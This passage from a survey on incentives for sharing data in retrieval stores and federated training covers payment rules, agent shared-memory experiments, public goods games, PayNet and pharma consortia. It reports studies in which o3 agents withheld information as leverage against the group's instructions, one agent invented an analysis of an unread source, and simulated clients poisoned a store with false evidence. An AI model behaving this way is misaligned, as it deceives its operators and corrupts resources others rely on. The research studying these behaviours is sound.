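Suppose a specialist firm has v = 0.20, u = 0.04, c = 0.10, e = 0.05, a risk of 0.02 and s = 0.30. Its payment is 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.028 − 0.01 − 0.015 + 0.075 = 0.192. A second firm that copies the specialist's reports might have a duplicate risk of 0.9, which deducts 0.675 and leaves it with no payment. But overlapping wording doesn't show which firm copied the other, so a rival could eliminate the specialist's payment by copying its reports, unless the operator can tell which firm had them first.

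Unlike Alkarmi and colleagues' externality rule, the formula does not reimburse a client's costs, and it also deducts 28% of them from the client's payment. Suppose a report costs 1.00 to prepare and is worth 1.20 to the group. Even with no other deductions, the client receives only 0.92 and does better to stay out, although the group would have gained 0.20 overall. A scarcity bonus could make up the difference, but only for unusual reports.

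Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the market on FEVER, a set of claims that a system must label as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the evidence. They divided passages of evidence among simulated clients, about 12% of which cheated. Some cheats offered large collections that helped with the claims the operator used to choose clients, but gave false evidence about the claims in the final test. Others copied honest clients or used several identities. Each rule ranked the clients, bought from as many as the budget allowed, and used only their passages in the final test:

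| How the operator ranked clients | Accuracy, 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 47.5% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Volume | 7.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Leave-one-out | 8.5% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Shapley value | 20.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Shapley value, allowing for uncertainty | 45.5% | 54.5% | 59.2% |
| FedMark-FM | 46.5% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

In the largest market, the operator bought from 24 clients with false evidence when it ranked by volume, and from none when it used FedMark-FM. FedMark-FM's lead over the better alternatives is less certain. Treating all clients equally did as well as FedMark-FM with 50 clients, and with 200 the margins of error overlap. Equal treatment was also a stronger competitor than it sounds, because the simulated costs already included an allowance for risk.

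In another test, a small text generator read the passages and wrote the labels. It was right 39% of the time with FedMark-FM and 31% to 32% with three other rules. Guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, so the generator did slightly better than guessing with FedMark-FM and slightly worse with the other rules.

Most of FedMark-FM's protection comes from the deduction for risk. In a smaller market, the operator bought from three cheats on average without the deduction and from none with it. The deduction can also exclude useful clients. In a test with about 1,000 clients that measured only how much of the evidence the operator obtained, FedMark-FM achieved 53% of the best result, while ranking by Shapley value achieved 63%.

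The researchers designed both the cheats and the score used to detect them. Every cheat followed a script, including the attack they called "adaptive", and none changed its methods after losing a payment. Mohanty and colleagues' screen for planted passages stopped working once they reformatted the passages, so a score that detects a fixed set of cheats may not detect cheats that change their methods.

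Honest clients didn't adapt either, and each offered the same fixed collection under every payment rule. The poor result for volume therefore shows what happens when an operator buys the largest collections on offer. It doesn't show how much padding clients would add if they knew they were paid by volume, or whether a firm would contribute its best reports for a higher price. Simulating clients this way can show which rule selects the best passages from a given set, but not which passages each rule would attract.

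### Crediting clients in serving order

A second proposal in *FedMark-FM* shows why this matters. The Shapley value counts every possible joining order, but a working system retrieves passages first and applies an adapter afterwards. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the orders that match this sequence. In their example, two clients supply passages and one supplies an adapter:

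| Who takes part | Value of the system |
|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 0 |
| One passage supplier | 2 |
| Both passage suppliers | 3 |
| One passage supplier and the adapter | 5 |
| All three | 6 |

The ordinary Shapley value gives each of the three clients 2. In serving order, the two passage suppliers always come before the adapter's supplier. Whichever passage supplier comes first adds 2 and the other adds 1, so each gets 1.5 on average across the two possible orders. The adapter then raises the value from 3 to 6, so its supplier gets 3.

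To see what this does to the motive to supply passages, suppose that the adapter already exists and each passage supplier can decide whether to take part. If only one does, it gets 3.5 under the Shapley value and 2 in serving order. The outcome depends on what its passages cost to prepare:

| Cost to each passage supplier | Shapley value | Serving order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Both take part | One takes part |
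| 2.5 | One takes part | Neither takes part |

Serving order is better at a cost of 1.7, because the second supplier would raise the system's value by only 1 and the group is better off without it. At a cost of 2.5, serving order is much worse. A single supplier would raise the system's value from 0 to 5, but it would receive only 2, so it stays out and the adapter is useless. If passages had no value until someone supplied an adapter, serving order would pay nothing for them.

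Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that serving order is the only rule that meets a certain set of conditions. One condition is that a client earns nothing from value that depends on a later contributor, so the proof doesn't establish whether the rule is fair. They say this condition is a deliberate choice and that an operator can use the ordinary Shapley value instead. Serving order has the advantage that passage suppliers can't increase their pay by making their passages appear to work especially well with someone's adapter.

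They also tested whether serving order affected accuracy. The order changed which clients the operator bought from, but accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. They conclude that the choice of order affects fairness and not performance. But the test did not allow passage suppliers to leave when their pay fell, and such departures are the most likely way for the rule to damage a shared store.

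### What AI agents leave in a shared memory

Researchers can let AI agents choose what to contribute. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving intermediate results. Two of the agents were partners, and each needed a number that only the other could calculate. For example, both had to multiply the sum of one number's digits by the sum of another's, but each had only one of the numbers. All four agents used the same store, but their instructions described it as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

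A second researcher rebuilt the system without seeing the original and repeated the test. The table shows how often at least one partner wrote to the store, and how often both partners then gave the right answer:

| Model | A partner wrote, original | A partner wrote, repeat | Both right, original | Both right, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | – | 68% | – |
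| GPT-5.4 mini | 69% | 36% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 100% | 31% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 32% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dashes mark a test in which nearly every run failed because the model's replies had the wrong format. Most figures come from about 50 runs.

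This table doesn't rank the agents by generosity. In a further experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with the same instructions, and the agents wrote about as often as before. GPT-6 Astra wrote in all 50 runs whether or not anyone else could see the result. The agents were apparently making notes for themselves, which their partners happened to find. An agent that wrote nothing wasn't refusing to share either, since it had no sign that anyone else was there.

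Models that rarely wrote to the store could still use its contents. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, both partners answered correctly in 48 of 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in all 50 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The original prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 to 1. The number in which a partner wrote anything fell from 50 to 28, and to 23 in the second researcher's system. An operator whose clients are AI agents might therefore get more contributions by changing a default instruction than by paying for them. The agents' users would need to know about the change, because an agent that treats a shared store as its own notebook may put their private information there.

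### Agents that know others can read

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions. Each agent had eight functions and could test each one eight times. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same functions, so pooling their results would give them up to 40 tests of each. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't tell the agents to use it. Posting carried no penalty, and helping another agent didn't lower an agent's own score.

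Of 13 models, GPT-6 Astra posted the most, about 35 messages per group. Gemini 4 Argon posted about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. The board raised Argon's average score from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the score for always predicting zero. Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1, and the other models gained little or nothing.

Timing explains part of this. In one group, Argon agents asked each other not to use their tests until they had divided up the work. Astra agents working on the same functions shared results only after using up most of their tests. Claude Fable 5.1 agents usually solved the problem alone and then posted a summary, often when no other agent would read it. A rule that counted messages would have rewarded those summaries as much as the early results that changed what other agents did.

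Agents posted more when their tasks overlapped. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents wrote about the same number of messages before first reading another agent's message, whether or not they had functions in common. After that, they wrote about 32 more messages if they had all their functions in common and 8 more if they had none. Sol and Astra posted least with 32 tests per function, when they needed little help. This fits ShareMem's earlier finding that agents with good notes of their own gain little from a pool.

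A second version of the experiment suggests some reasons why agents don't contribute. Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board and left a file in a shared folder with a fictitious agent's request for others to post their data. Some Fable agents judged the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, and other agents reasoned that sharing wouldn't improve their own score. A GPT-5.6 Terra agent planned to share its results but finished without doing so. Only the agents that decided sharing wouldn't help them were free-riding in the usual sense. Payment might change their decision, but it wouldn't help an agent that had forgotten to share. Agents that distrusted the request may have been right to do so.

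### Telling refusal from failure

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tried to measure the difference directly. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces held by others to complete tasks. Their instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue. Sending a piece cost the sender nothing but also earned it nothing.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If the system makes every request, an agent's main job is to send what others ask for. If the system answers every request, the agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its finished tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of what a simple, fully cooperative program achieved:

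| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent what others needed but handled its own tasks badly. The three OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information.

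That conclusion is convincing for o3. In about 39% of its private reasoning notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such notes. The case against o3-mini is weaker. It answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated, yet its results fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. A model that was unwilling to share should have done badly in both versions. The automatic system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up.

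Yadav and colleagues also tried two remedies. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100 out of a possible 204. Explicitly telling agents to send whatever others asked for raised o3's output to about 63 tasks. For GPT-5 mini, the instruction helped more than the bonus. The bonus didn't encourage padding here because the system could check that each piece was genuine and ignored duplicates.

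All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models do not reliably cooperate more. OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, and Yadav and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which models that reason at length free-rode more in public goods games.

### A shared energy reserve

In the experiments so far, agents lost nothing by cooperating. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of four households that shared an energy reserve. Each day, an agent could store its surplus electricity or contribute some to the reserve. At night, it could switch off some appliances and draw on the reserve for what it still needed. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and told it that the reserve was shared and that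 heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity.

The households together needed 11 kWh from the reserve each night. The researchers varied the most that the reserve could regain in a day, which happened when it was half full. The table shows how far the reserve stood below that half-full level, averaged over 24 rounds:

| Model | Regains up to 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
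| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

The agents overdrew the reserve only when it couldn't meet their needs. In the hardest condition, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half. A modest cut in demand would have avoided this. The gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh is less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, and each household had 3 kWh of demand that it could switch off.

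Self-interest alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's, but would run it down much as the agents did if they valued it at 90%. The agents may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate, and the experiment doesn't show which. When the researchers had the models reason for longer, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, which suggests that poor planning was a large part of its problem. GPT and Grok didn't improve.

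This experiment models only part of the problem with a shared retrieval store, because electricity, unlike passages, is a rival good. It is closer to a store of price reports that loses its value unless clients keep adding new ones. Shortsighted agents might neglect such a store too, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report contributions to the reserve separately from withdrawals.

Tests on AI agents are direct evidence of how a store's clients behave when those clients are AI agents, but they are a poor guide to what a firm's managers would do. The evidence is limited even for agents, because each group in these four studies consisted of copies of one model, which may work together more easily than agents from different companies, and because no agent could gain by misleading a competitor.

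### People in public goods games

Economists have studied free-riding in people for decades, usually with a game in which each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who contributed nothing. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one player keeps all 20 tokens, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. A player who cares only about money should therefore contribute nothing, and a self-interested participant in an open store has the same incentive.

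Most people don't behave that way at first. In a 1995 survey of these experiments, the economist John Ledyard reported that players typically begin by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens and contribute less as they repeat the game.

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) helps explain the decline. In the experiment, 44 students stated how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others did, though usually somewhat less than the others' average. About 30% would give nothing whatever the others gave.

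Even one free-rider can drive down contributions in a group like this. Suppose three players each contribute 12 tokens in the first round and then match the average that the other players gave in the previous round, while a fourth player never contributes. The three each give 8 tokens in the second round, 5.3 in the third and less than 2 by the sixth, although none of them set out to free-ride.

Conditional cooperation depends on seeing what others give. In public goods experiments, people give tokens, which are easy to count, but the members of a shared store may see only how many passages each client has added, not how useful they are. If its rivals pad the store with passages of little use, a firm that wants to do its fair share could end up doing the same to match their count.

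Punishment can reverse the decline in contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players see one another's contributions and pay to reduce someone else's earnings. When the same people stayed together, contributions rose close to the maximum with punishment and fell without it. However, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities, and in some of them players often punished people who had contributed more than they had. Competing firms would have a stronger reason to do this. If members of a store could penalize each other by reporting bad passages, a firm might use false reports to drive out the rival whose contributions are most useful.

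Outside the laboratory, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found communities that had looked after shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount that members of these communities monitored one another's use and increased the penalties for repeated violations. They also cite laboratory studies in which people overused a shared resource more often when they were unsure of its size or when participants differed from one another. Clients of a shared store face similar difficulties because their needs differ and they can't easily tell what the store is worth to them.

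These games are the best available evidence on whether people contribute when free-riding would pay. But the players are mostly students who risk small sums and don't have to justify their choices to anyone, while a manager who shares a market report may have to justify the decision to lawyers and shareholders. The shared good is also much simpler in the games, because every token contributed benefits everyone by a known amount, which isn't true of passages. There seem to be no published experiments in which people choose which documents to put into a store that a model searches, or how much data to give to a jointly trained model. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving each participant some documents and a private list of questions, then paying for correct answers under open and members-only rules.

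## What existing data pools show

There seems to be no public record of rival firms contributing to a shared retrieval store and training a model on it. However, lenders have exchanged their customers' payment records for decades, and drug companies have trained models together on confidential measurements. Managers at these firms had far more at stake than students in a laboratory game. Their data was also simpler than market reports, because a late payment means much the same thing to every lender.

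### PayNet, a members-only pool of loan records

In 2001 PayNet set up a credit bureau for US lenders that finance trucks, tractors, copiers and other equipment for small businesses. Until then, these lenders regularly approved loans without knowing whether the applicant had repaid similar ones. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) follows 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest. By 2021, PayNet held records of 25 million loans and leases worth $1.7 trillion.

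Only members can buy reports on borrowers, and each member must share all its past, present and future credit files. PayNet's other rules deal with several problems that also arise in a shared retrieval store:

| Problem | PayNet's rule |
|---|---|
| A member shares only some of its records | PayNet takes the records directly from the lender's internal systems |
| A member shares false records | PayNet audits members, compares their records with other lenders' and with public filings, and expels lenders that misreport |
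| A member copies the pool and leaves | Members buy one borrower's report at a time and can't download records in bulk |
| Rivals use the pool to find a member's customers | Reports don't name the lender, and members can't search by industry, place or type of equipment |

Liberti and colleagues believe these rules ensure complete sharing, and contrast PayNet with a compulsory scheme in which lenders manipulated the information they shared. They base this on the rules, not on a count of false records. Loans are also easier to check than documents, because a public filing can confirm that a loan exists, but few outside sources could confirm a firm's sales forecast.

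The rule against copying would be hard to apply to joint training. A CoRAG client retrieves passages for all its training questions, so it could collect much of the store through ordinary training. If the operator ran both the searches and the training, it would never have to release the passages, but it would see the client's private questions.

### What lenders feared to reveal

A lender's payment records show which of its customers are reliable. A rival without those records can't tell whether a new applicant is a good customer looking for a better deal or someone other lenders have already turned away. Keeping the records secret therefore protects a lender from competition. A lender that shares them gives up this protection in exchange for information about other lenders' customers.

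To measure the protection, Liberti and colleagues calculated the share of borrowers who left their lender each quarter, which they call the switch rate. They calculated it separately for each type of equipment in each of nine US regions, using the contracts of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers. Members had to hand over old files as well as new ones, so the researchers could also see how each lender had behaved before it joined. The typical switch rate was 3%, about half the normal rate for credit cards. A low rate suggests that rivals know too little about borrowers to compete for them.

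Lenders took an average of 5.2 years to join PayNet. A lender joined about 1.5 years sooner if the rate at which customers switched lenders in its existing markets was one standard deviation higher, because it was already losing customers and had less to protect. It joined about 1.6 years later if the rate was one standard deviation higher in markets it might expand into, presumably because it could win customers there without PayNet's help. After joining, lenders entered 20% more new markets per year than before.

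Lenders tended to join later if they were small, specialised in a few types of equipment, or had a large share of their markets. The 23 that joined in the first two years were mostly larger and operated in more regions. Large lenders relied more on statistical models, which improve with more data, while specialists relied more on private knowledge of their customers. This may explain why large lenders joined early, even though the company with more data shares less of it in Tsoy and Konstantinov's taxi model. A firm's decision to share market reports may therefore depend more on how much of its advantage comes from those reports than on how many it has.

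The first members also took the risk seen in the three-client game, that they would contribute and nobody else would. Before PayNet opened, the bank Wells Fargo told a trade magazine that "somebody has to take a leap of faith" and that the bureau would work only if significant companies contributed. An operator starting a retrieval store might therefore do best to first recruit a few large firms whose business depends least on secrecy.

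### When staying out becomes costly

In the members-only game, a client that stays out always gets zero, but lenders that stayed out of PayNet did worse as others joined. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's quarterly chance of leaving a non-member rose by 0.7 percentage points, almost 25% of the average switch rate. If the quarterly rate rose from 3% to 3.7% and stayed there, a non-member with 1,000 borrowers would lose about 25 more of them in a year.

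The borrowers who left also seem to have been among the better ones. When PayNet's membership in a non-member's markets doubled, the non-member lost about an eighth of its market share, and the proportion of its contracts with late payments rose by 0.5 percentage points. Non-members joined sooner when more of their competitors belonged, especially if they were already losing many customers.

Part of the explanation may be that rivals' records overlap. Borrowers in the sample had 1.7 lenders on average, so even if a lender shared nothing, a competitor could reveal how a customer they had in common paid. The lender then had less information left to protect. The same could happen with market reports, since a firm gains little by hiding a price list once a rival has contributed the same prices. A firm whose reports contain information nobody else has would feel much less pressure to contribute.

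This pressure can make firms join a pool that leaves them worse off. In the three-client example, a client whose contribution costs 70 stays out because it would receive passages worth only 64. But if staying out costs it 10 in lost business once the other two have joined, it will join and lose 6 rather than stay out and lose 10, even though it would prefer that the store had never existed. High membership is therefore weak evidence that every member benefits.

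PayNet's effects on borrowers were mixed too. In the three years after PayNet first received a borrower's file, total credit rose by 8.6% for borrowers who had not recently been more than 30 days late with a payment, and fell by 9.7% for those who had. The borrowers who had been late made fewer late payments afterwards. Borrowers had no say in whether their lenders joined, just as the people described in a firm's documents would usually have no say in whether the firm shared those documents.

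### Ten drug companies and one model

In contrast to PayNet, drug companies train a model together but keep their records to themselves. Each company has tested large numbers of chemical compounds and treats many of their structures as secrets. Their joint projects provide evidence about training a model together, but not about sharing text.

The largest pool was MELLODDY, an EU-backed project in which ten companies took part from 2019 to 2022. According to the project's own paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), they used more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies jointly trained the first part of a neural network and each added a private final part for its own laboratory tests, so no company had to match its tests to another's.

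All ten companies got better models, but the gains were modest. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports average improvements in "proximity to perfection" of 4% for models that sort compounds into classes and 2% for models that predict quantities. If that term means the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, a classification score of 0.70 would have risen only to about 0.71.

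The companies also measured how many compounds their models could make confident predictions about. By the end of the project, this number had risen by a median of 12%. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* had reported a 5.5% increase in an interim assessment. For a company looking for new kinds of drugs, the wider range of compounds may be more useful than the slightly better scores.

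Adding data kept improving the models, but by less and less. The improvements were markedly larger for safety tests and for predictions of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Companies also have less reason to compete over these subjects than over which compounds might treat a disease. It may therefore be easier to start a pool with material that is useful to everyone but gives nobody much of an advantage.

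An average gain doesn't show whether the companies that contributed most also benefited most. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies, as saying, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." He added that companies that put in a little got more. This is one person's recollection, but a smaller project with published results for each company supports it.

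### Who gained when four companies shared models

*A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi combined models that predict the result of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to show whether a chemical causes mutations. Each company trained a simple model on its own compounds, then sent a university the model's coefficients and the averages and standard deviations of its inputs, but no chemical structures.

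The university combined the models by majority vote, counting a compound as mutagenic if at least three of the four models did. It tested the result on 2,442 compounds from published research that none of the companies had used for training. The table gives a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The researchers concealed which company was which:

| Company | Compounds used in training | Score, own model | Score, majority vote | Gain |
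|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,894 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| B | 1,098 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| C | 1,010 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| D | 1,232 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Of the four companies, Company A supplied about two-thirds of the training compounds and gained by far the least. Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that companies with more data tended to gain less, although they say in one passage that all four gained similar amounts, which is inconsistent with their figures. They also cite an earlier collaboration, Profile-QSAR, in which smaller contributors gained more than larger ones.

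Whether A gained at all depended on how the university combined the models. The researchers also tried counting a compound as mutagenic if any of the four models did:

| | Mutagenic compounds detected | Harmless compounds wrongly flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | 73% | 26% | 0.47 |
| Majority vote | 70% | 19% | 0.51 |
| Any one model | 94% | 64% | 0.36 |

A would have had a better overall score alone than under the third rule, because the rule passed on every model's false alarms to everyone. The rule might still suit a company that wants an early warning and can afford to test many harmless compounds. Three algorithms trained to combine the predictions instead all had the same results as A's own model, to two decimal places. They may have learned to follow A, which would be surprising because they could have learned the higher-scoring majority rule.

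In a second test, closer to what each company would want from a pool, each company tried the other three companies' models on a new set of its own compounds, again using a majority vote. The models detected 67% of B's mutagenic compounds and 62% of D's, but only 49% of A's. (C tested only 59 compounds, and judging by its scores, just one was mutagenic.) A did worst partly because its test left out its own model, the strongest of the four. In the pool, A gives the others that model and receives three weaker ones that contain less information about its compounds.

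CoRAG's client 8 and the well-supplied agents in ShareMem also gained little from pooling, but researchers had chosen what each of them held. The Ames project found the same pattern with real companies' data. Company A might still take part if it loses almost nothing by sharing, as may have been the case here. If it stood to lose a lot, the other companies might have to pay it or offer it something else.

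### The newer consortia

Several drug companies have started new projects since 2025, with different rules about who benefits:

| Project | Who takes part | What they provide | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated OpenFold3 | AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda | Model updates from training on private protein structures | The participants |
| AISB Bind | AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson | Model updates from training on structures, binding measurements and screening results | The participants |
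| TuneLab | Eli Lilly and about 50 other companies | Lilly provides models, and the others let it train them on their data | Lilly and the companies it admits |
| Ligand-AI | Pfizer, the Structural Genomics Consortium and others | New measurements of how proteins interact with small molecules | Anyone |
| OpenBind | Led by Diamond Light Source, a UK research facility | New structures and binding measurements | Anyone |

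The first two belong to a nine-company network run by Apheris, a Berlin firm that supplies the software. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson founded the OpenFold3 project, and three more companies joined in October 2025 (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). OpenFold3 predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. The five companies improved it with more than 20,000 private structures.

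The result was considerably better than MELLODDY's modest gains might suggest. Apheris reports in *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that, on 1,056 private structures held back for testing, the joint model was accurate 10 to 11 percentage points more often than the best public model. It also beat every model trained on a single company's data. The second comparison matters more to a company deciding whether to join, because a company can adapt the public model to its own data without help. Apheris sells the technology, so it has an interest in reporting success, and its overall figures don't show how the benefit varied between the five companies.

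Three of the five went on to found AISB Bind with AstraZeneca. Repeated participation is a good sign, because a company that has already received one joint model could keep it and stop contributing. Astex and Takeda aren't among the founders, but this doesn't show that they were dissatisfied, since members choose projects that suit their research and the new one has a different purpose.

It's less clear whether outsiders will benefit from the OpenFold3 project. Amsen writes that the companies will train it "so that the public tool improves for everyone", which would make the improvement a public good. But Apheris states that the improved model belongs to the companies that took part.

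Lilly started TuneLab differently, by providing working models before anyone else had contributed. This removes the risk of contributing alone, and the operator of a shared store could do the same by stocking it first. More than 600 companies had applied by April 2026, according to Amsen, and Lilly had admitted about 50. It interviews applicants and assesses "the rigor behind their science", partly to prevent unequal participation. A rule that admits anyone who contributes has no such safeguard, and a rule of that kind let client C ruin the members-only store.

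### What stays out of open pools

The Protein Data Bank is an archive of protein structures that anyone can use, whether or not they contribute. Researchers have deposited more than 240,000 structures in it over several decades. Open pools can therefore grow large, even though the simplest game model predicts that they will stay empty. That model leaves out other reasons to contribute, such as scientific recognition or a funder's requirements.

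But the archive has relatively little of what drug companies need. Apheris counts about 10,600 structures, or 4% of the total, that include an approved or experimental drug. The five companies in the OpenFold3 project had about twice as many relevant structures in their private collections. Part of the gap may exist because academic researchers study proteins for other reasons. Still, the companies could have deposited their structures in the archive but chose to keep them private. An open retrieval store could likewise attract thousands of documents and still lack the ones its users most want.

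Some companies now prefer to produce new data for everyone. Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that this might be better than "more complex federated learning". He thinks the main shortage is of varied data, which combining existing collections doesn't fully solve. A jointly funded project also doesn't require any company to reveal its past research, though companies could still free-ride by letting others pay.

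Companies sometimes give away results that they could have kept within the group. BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi put their four Ames models, which predict whether a chemical is likely to cause mutations, in a public repository where even a company that contributed nothing can download them. Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues argue that sharing safety information doesn't threaten any company's inventions. In terms of the participation game, the companies probably gave up almost nothing by contributing.

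### A shared memory for AI agents

Pools filled by AI agents are newer, and there is less evidence about them. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes one working group of agents that share a memory under a single human operator. Each agent keeps its own notes, and the group keeps separate archives and records of current tasks. A note enters the shared memory only with supporting evidence and the operator's approval.

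Before these rules existed, the system saved plausible notes automatically. A later audit found three false entries, which agents could have reloaded and acted on in the meantime. The error rate is unknown because nobody counted all the notes. No attacker or rival caused these errors, and a shared store would face the same risk from agents that summarise documents carelessly.

By late April 2026, the shared memory held 12 records of events and eight general rules. The operator had approved all the rules and all but two of the records. Cuadros and colleagues describe only one rejection, of a faulty draft of the system's own version list, which passed after revision. This is too little evidence to show how well the process would catch a false memory, and a person can read 12 records far more carefully than 12,000. The users of a larger memory might have to share the checking, as they do in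 PerMIT.

Approval also didn't stop agents from making things up. After the rules were in place, an agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator recorded the incident and added a rule that agents should decline to answer in such cases. Cuadros and colleagues present this as a way for the group to learn from failures, and don't claim that the system prevents them.

These data pools keep rejected and replaced records, a practice that would also suit a shared retrieval store. An operator that deletes a false passage may lose track of who contributed it and who relied on it. An operator that instead marks the passage as withdrawn and excludes it from searches can still examine the contributor's history when the next problem arises. However, keeping the passage could conflict with an owner's wish to withdraw its text completely.

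The group provides no test of free-riding or rivalry, because all its agents work for the same operator and none gains by misleading another.

### Four reasons to hold data back

Companies may withhold data because they fear free-riders, rivals, bad data or legal trouble. These reasons call for different remedies. But the evidence for each comes mostly from people who took part in pools, so it can't show how common each reason is among companies that stayed out.

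The evidence is strongest for fear of rivals. Lenders with more customers to protect joined PayNet later, and this behavior is better evidence than stated motives would be. The drug companies' refusal to share chemical structures also suggests fear of rivals. Rodríguez-Belenguer and colleagues write that companies usually exchange such structures only with non-competitors, in very limited numbers and after a complex approval process. Even when a model reveals no structures, its users must agree on what to predict, and a company may want to hide which biological target it is working on.

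Fear of free-riders appears less often in these records, perhaps because the pools excluded free-riders from the start. PayNet requires every file, and the AISB projects give models only to participants. Buchanan complained about a poor exchange between companies that all contributed, which a members-only rule wouldn't address. Payments based on what each company's data adds for the others might help, although no pool described here is known to have used them.

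Concerns about bad data mostly involve mismatched data. Marti Head of the drug company Amgen told Amsen that laboratories measure antibodies and similar drugs under different conditions and in different formats, which limits how well a joint model performs. Amgen is one of five companies testing joint training on such data in the FAITE project. Buchanan said that companies have to agree on a data standard before they share. The four companies in the Ames project chose the Ames test from a list of ten partly because it has a well-established procedure. Market reports follow no common procedure, so two honest firms could contribute figures for "sales" that measure different things.

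Legal risk overlaps with the fear of rivals. Apheris lists intellectual property, confidentiality and regulation as the reasons drug companies keep their structures in separate collections. It addresses these partly through contracts that distinguish what each company already owned from what the group produces. Lenders took on a different legal risk by sharing, because borrowers and other members can sue a lender that misreports. The threat of a lawsuit may keep records accurate, but in a store of opinions and forecasts it might instead discourage firms from contributing anything they weren't sure about.

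Keeping data inside each company protects it from rivals but makes it harder for others to check. Amsen's interviewees describe this as a matter of agreeing on standards and choosing suitable partners. PayNet, by contrast, can inspect the records because lenders trust it to hold them.

### Pools that never formed

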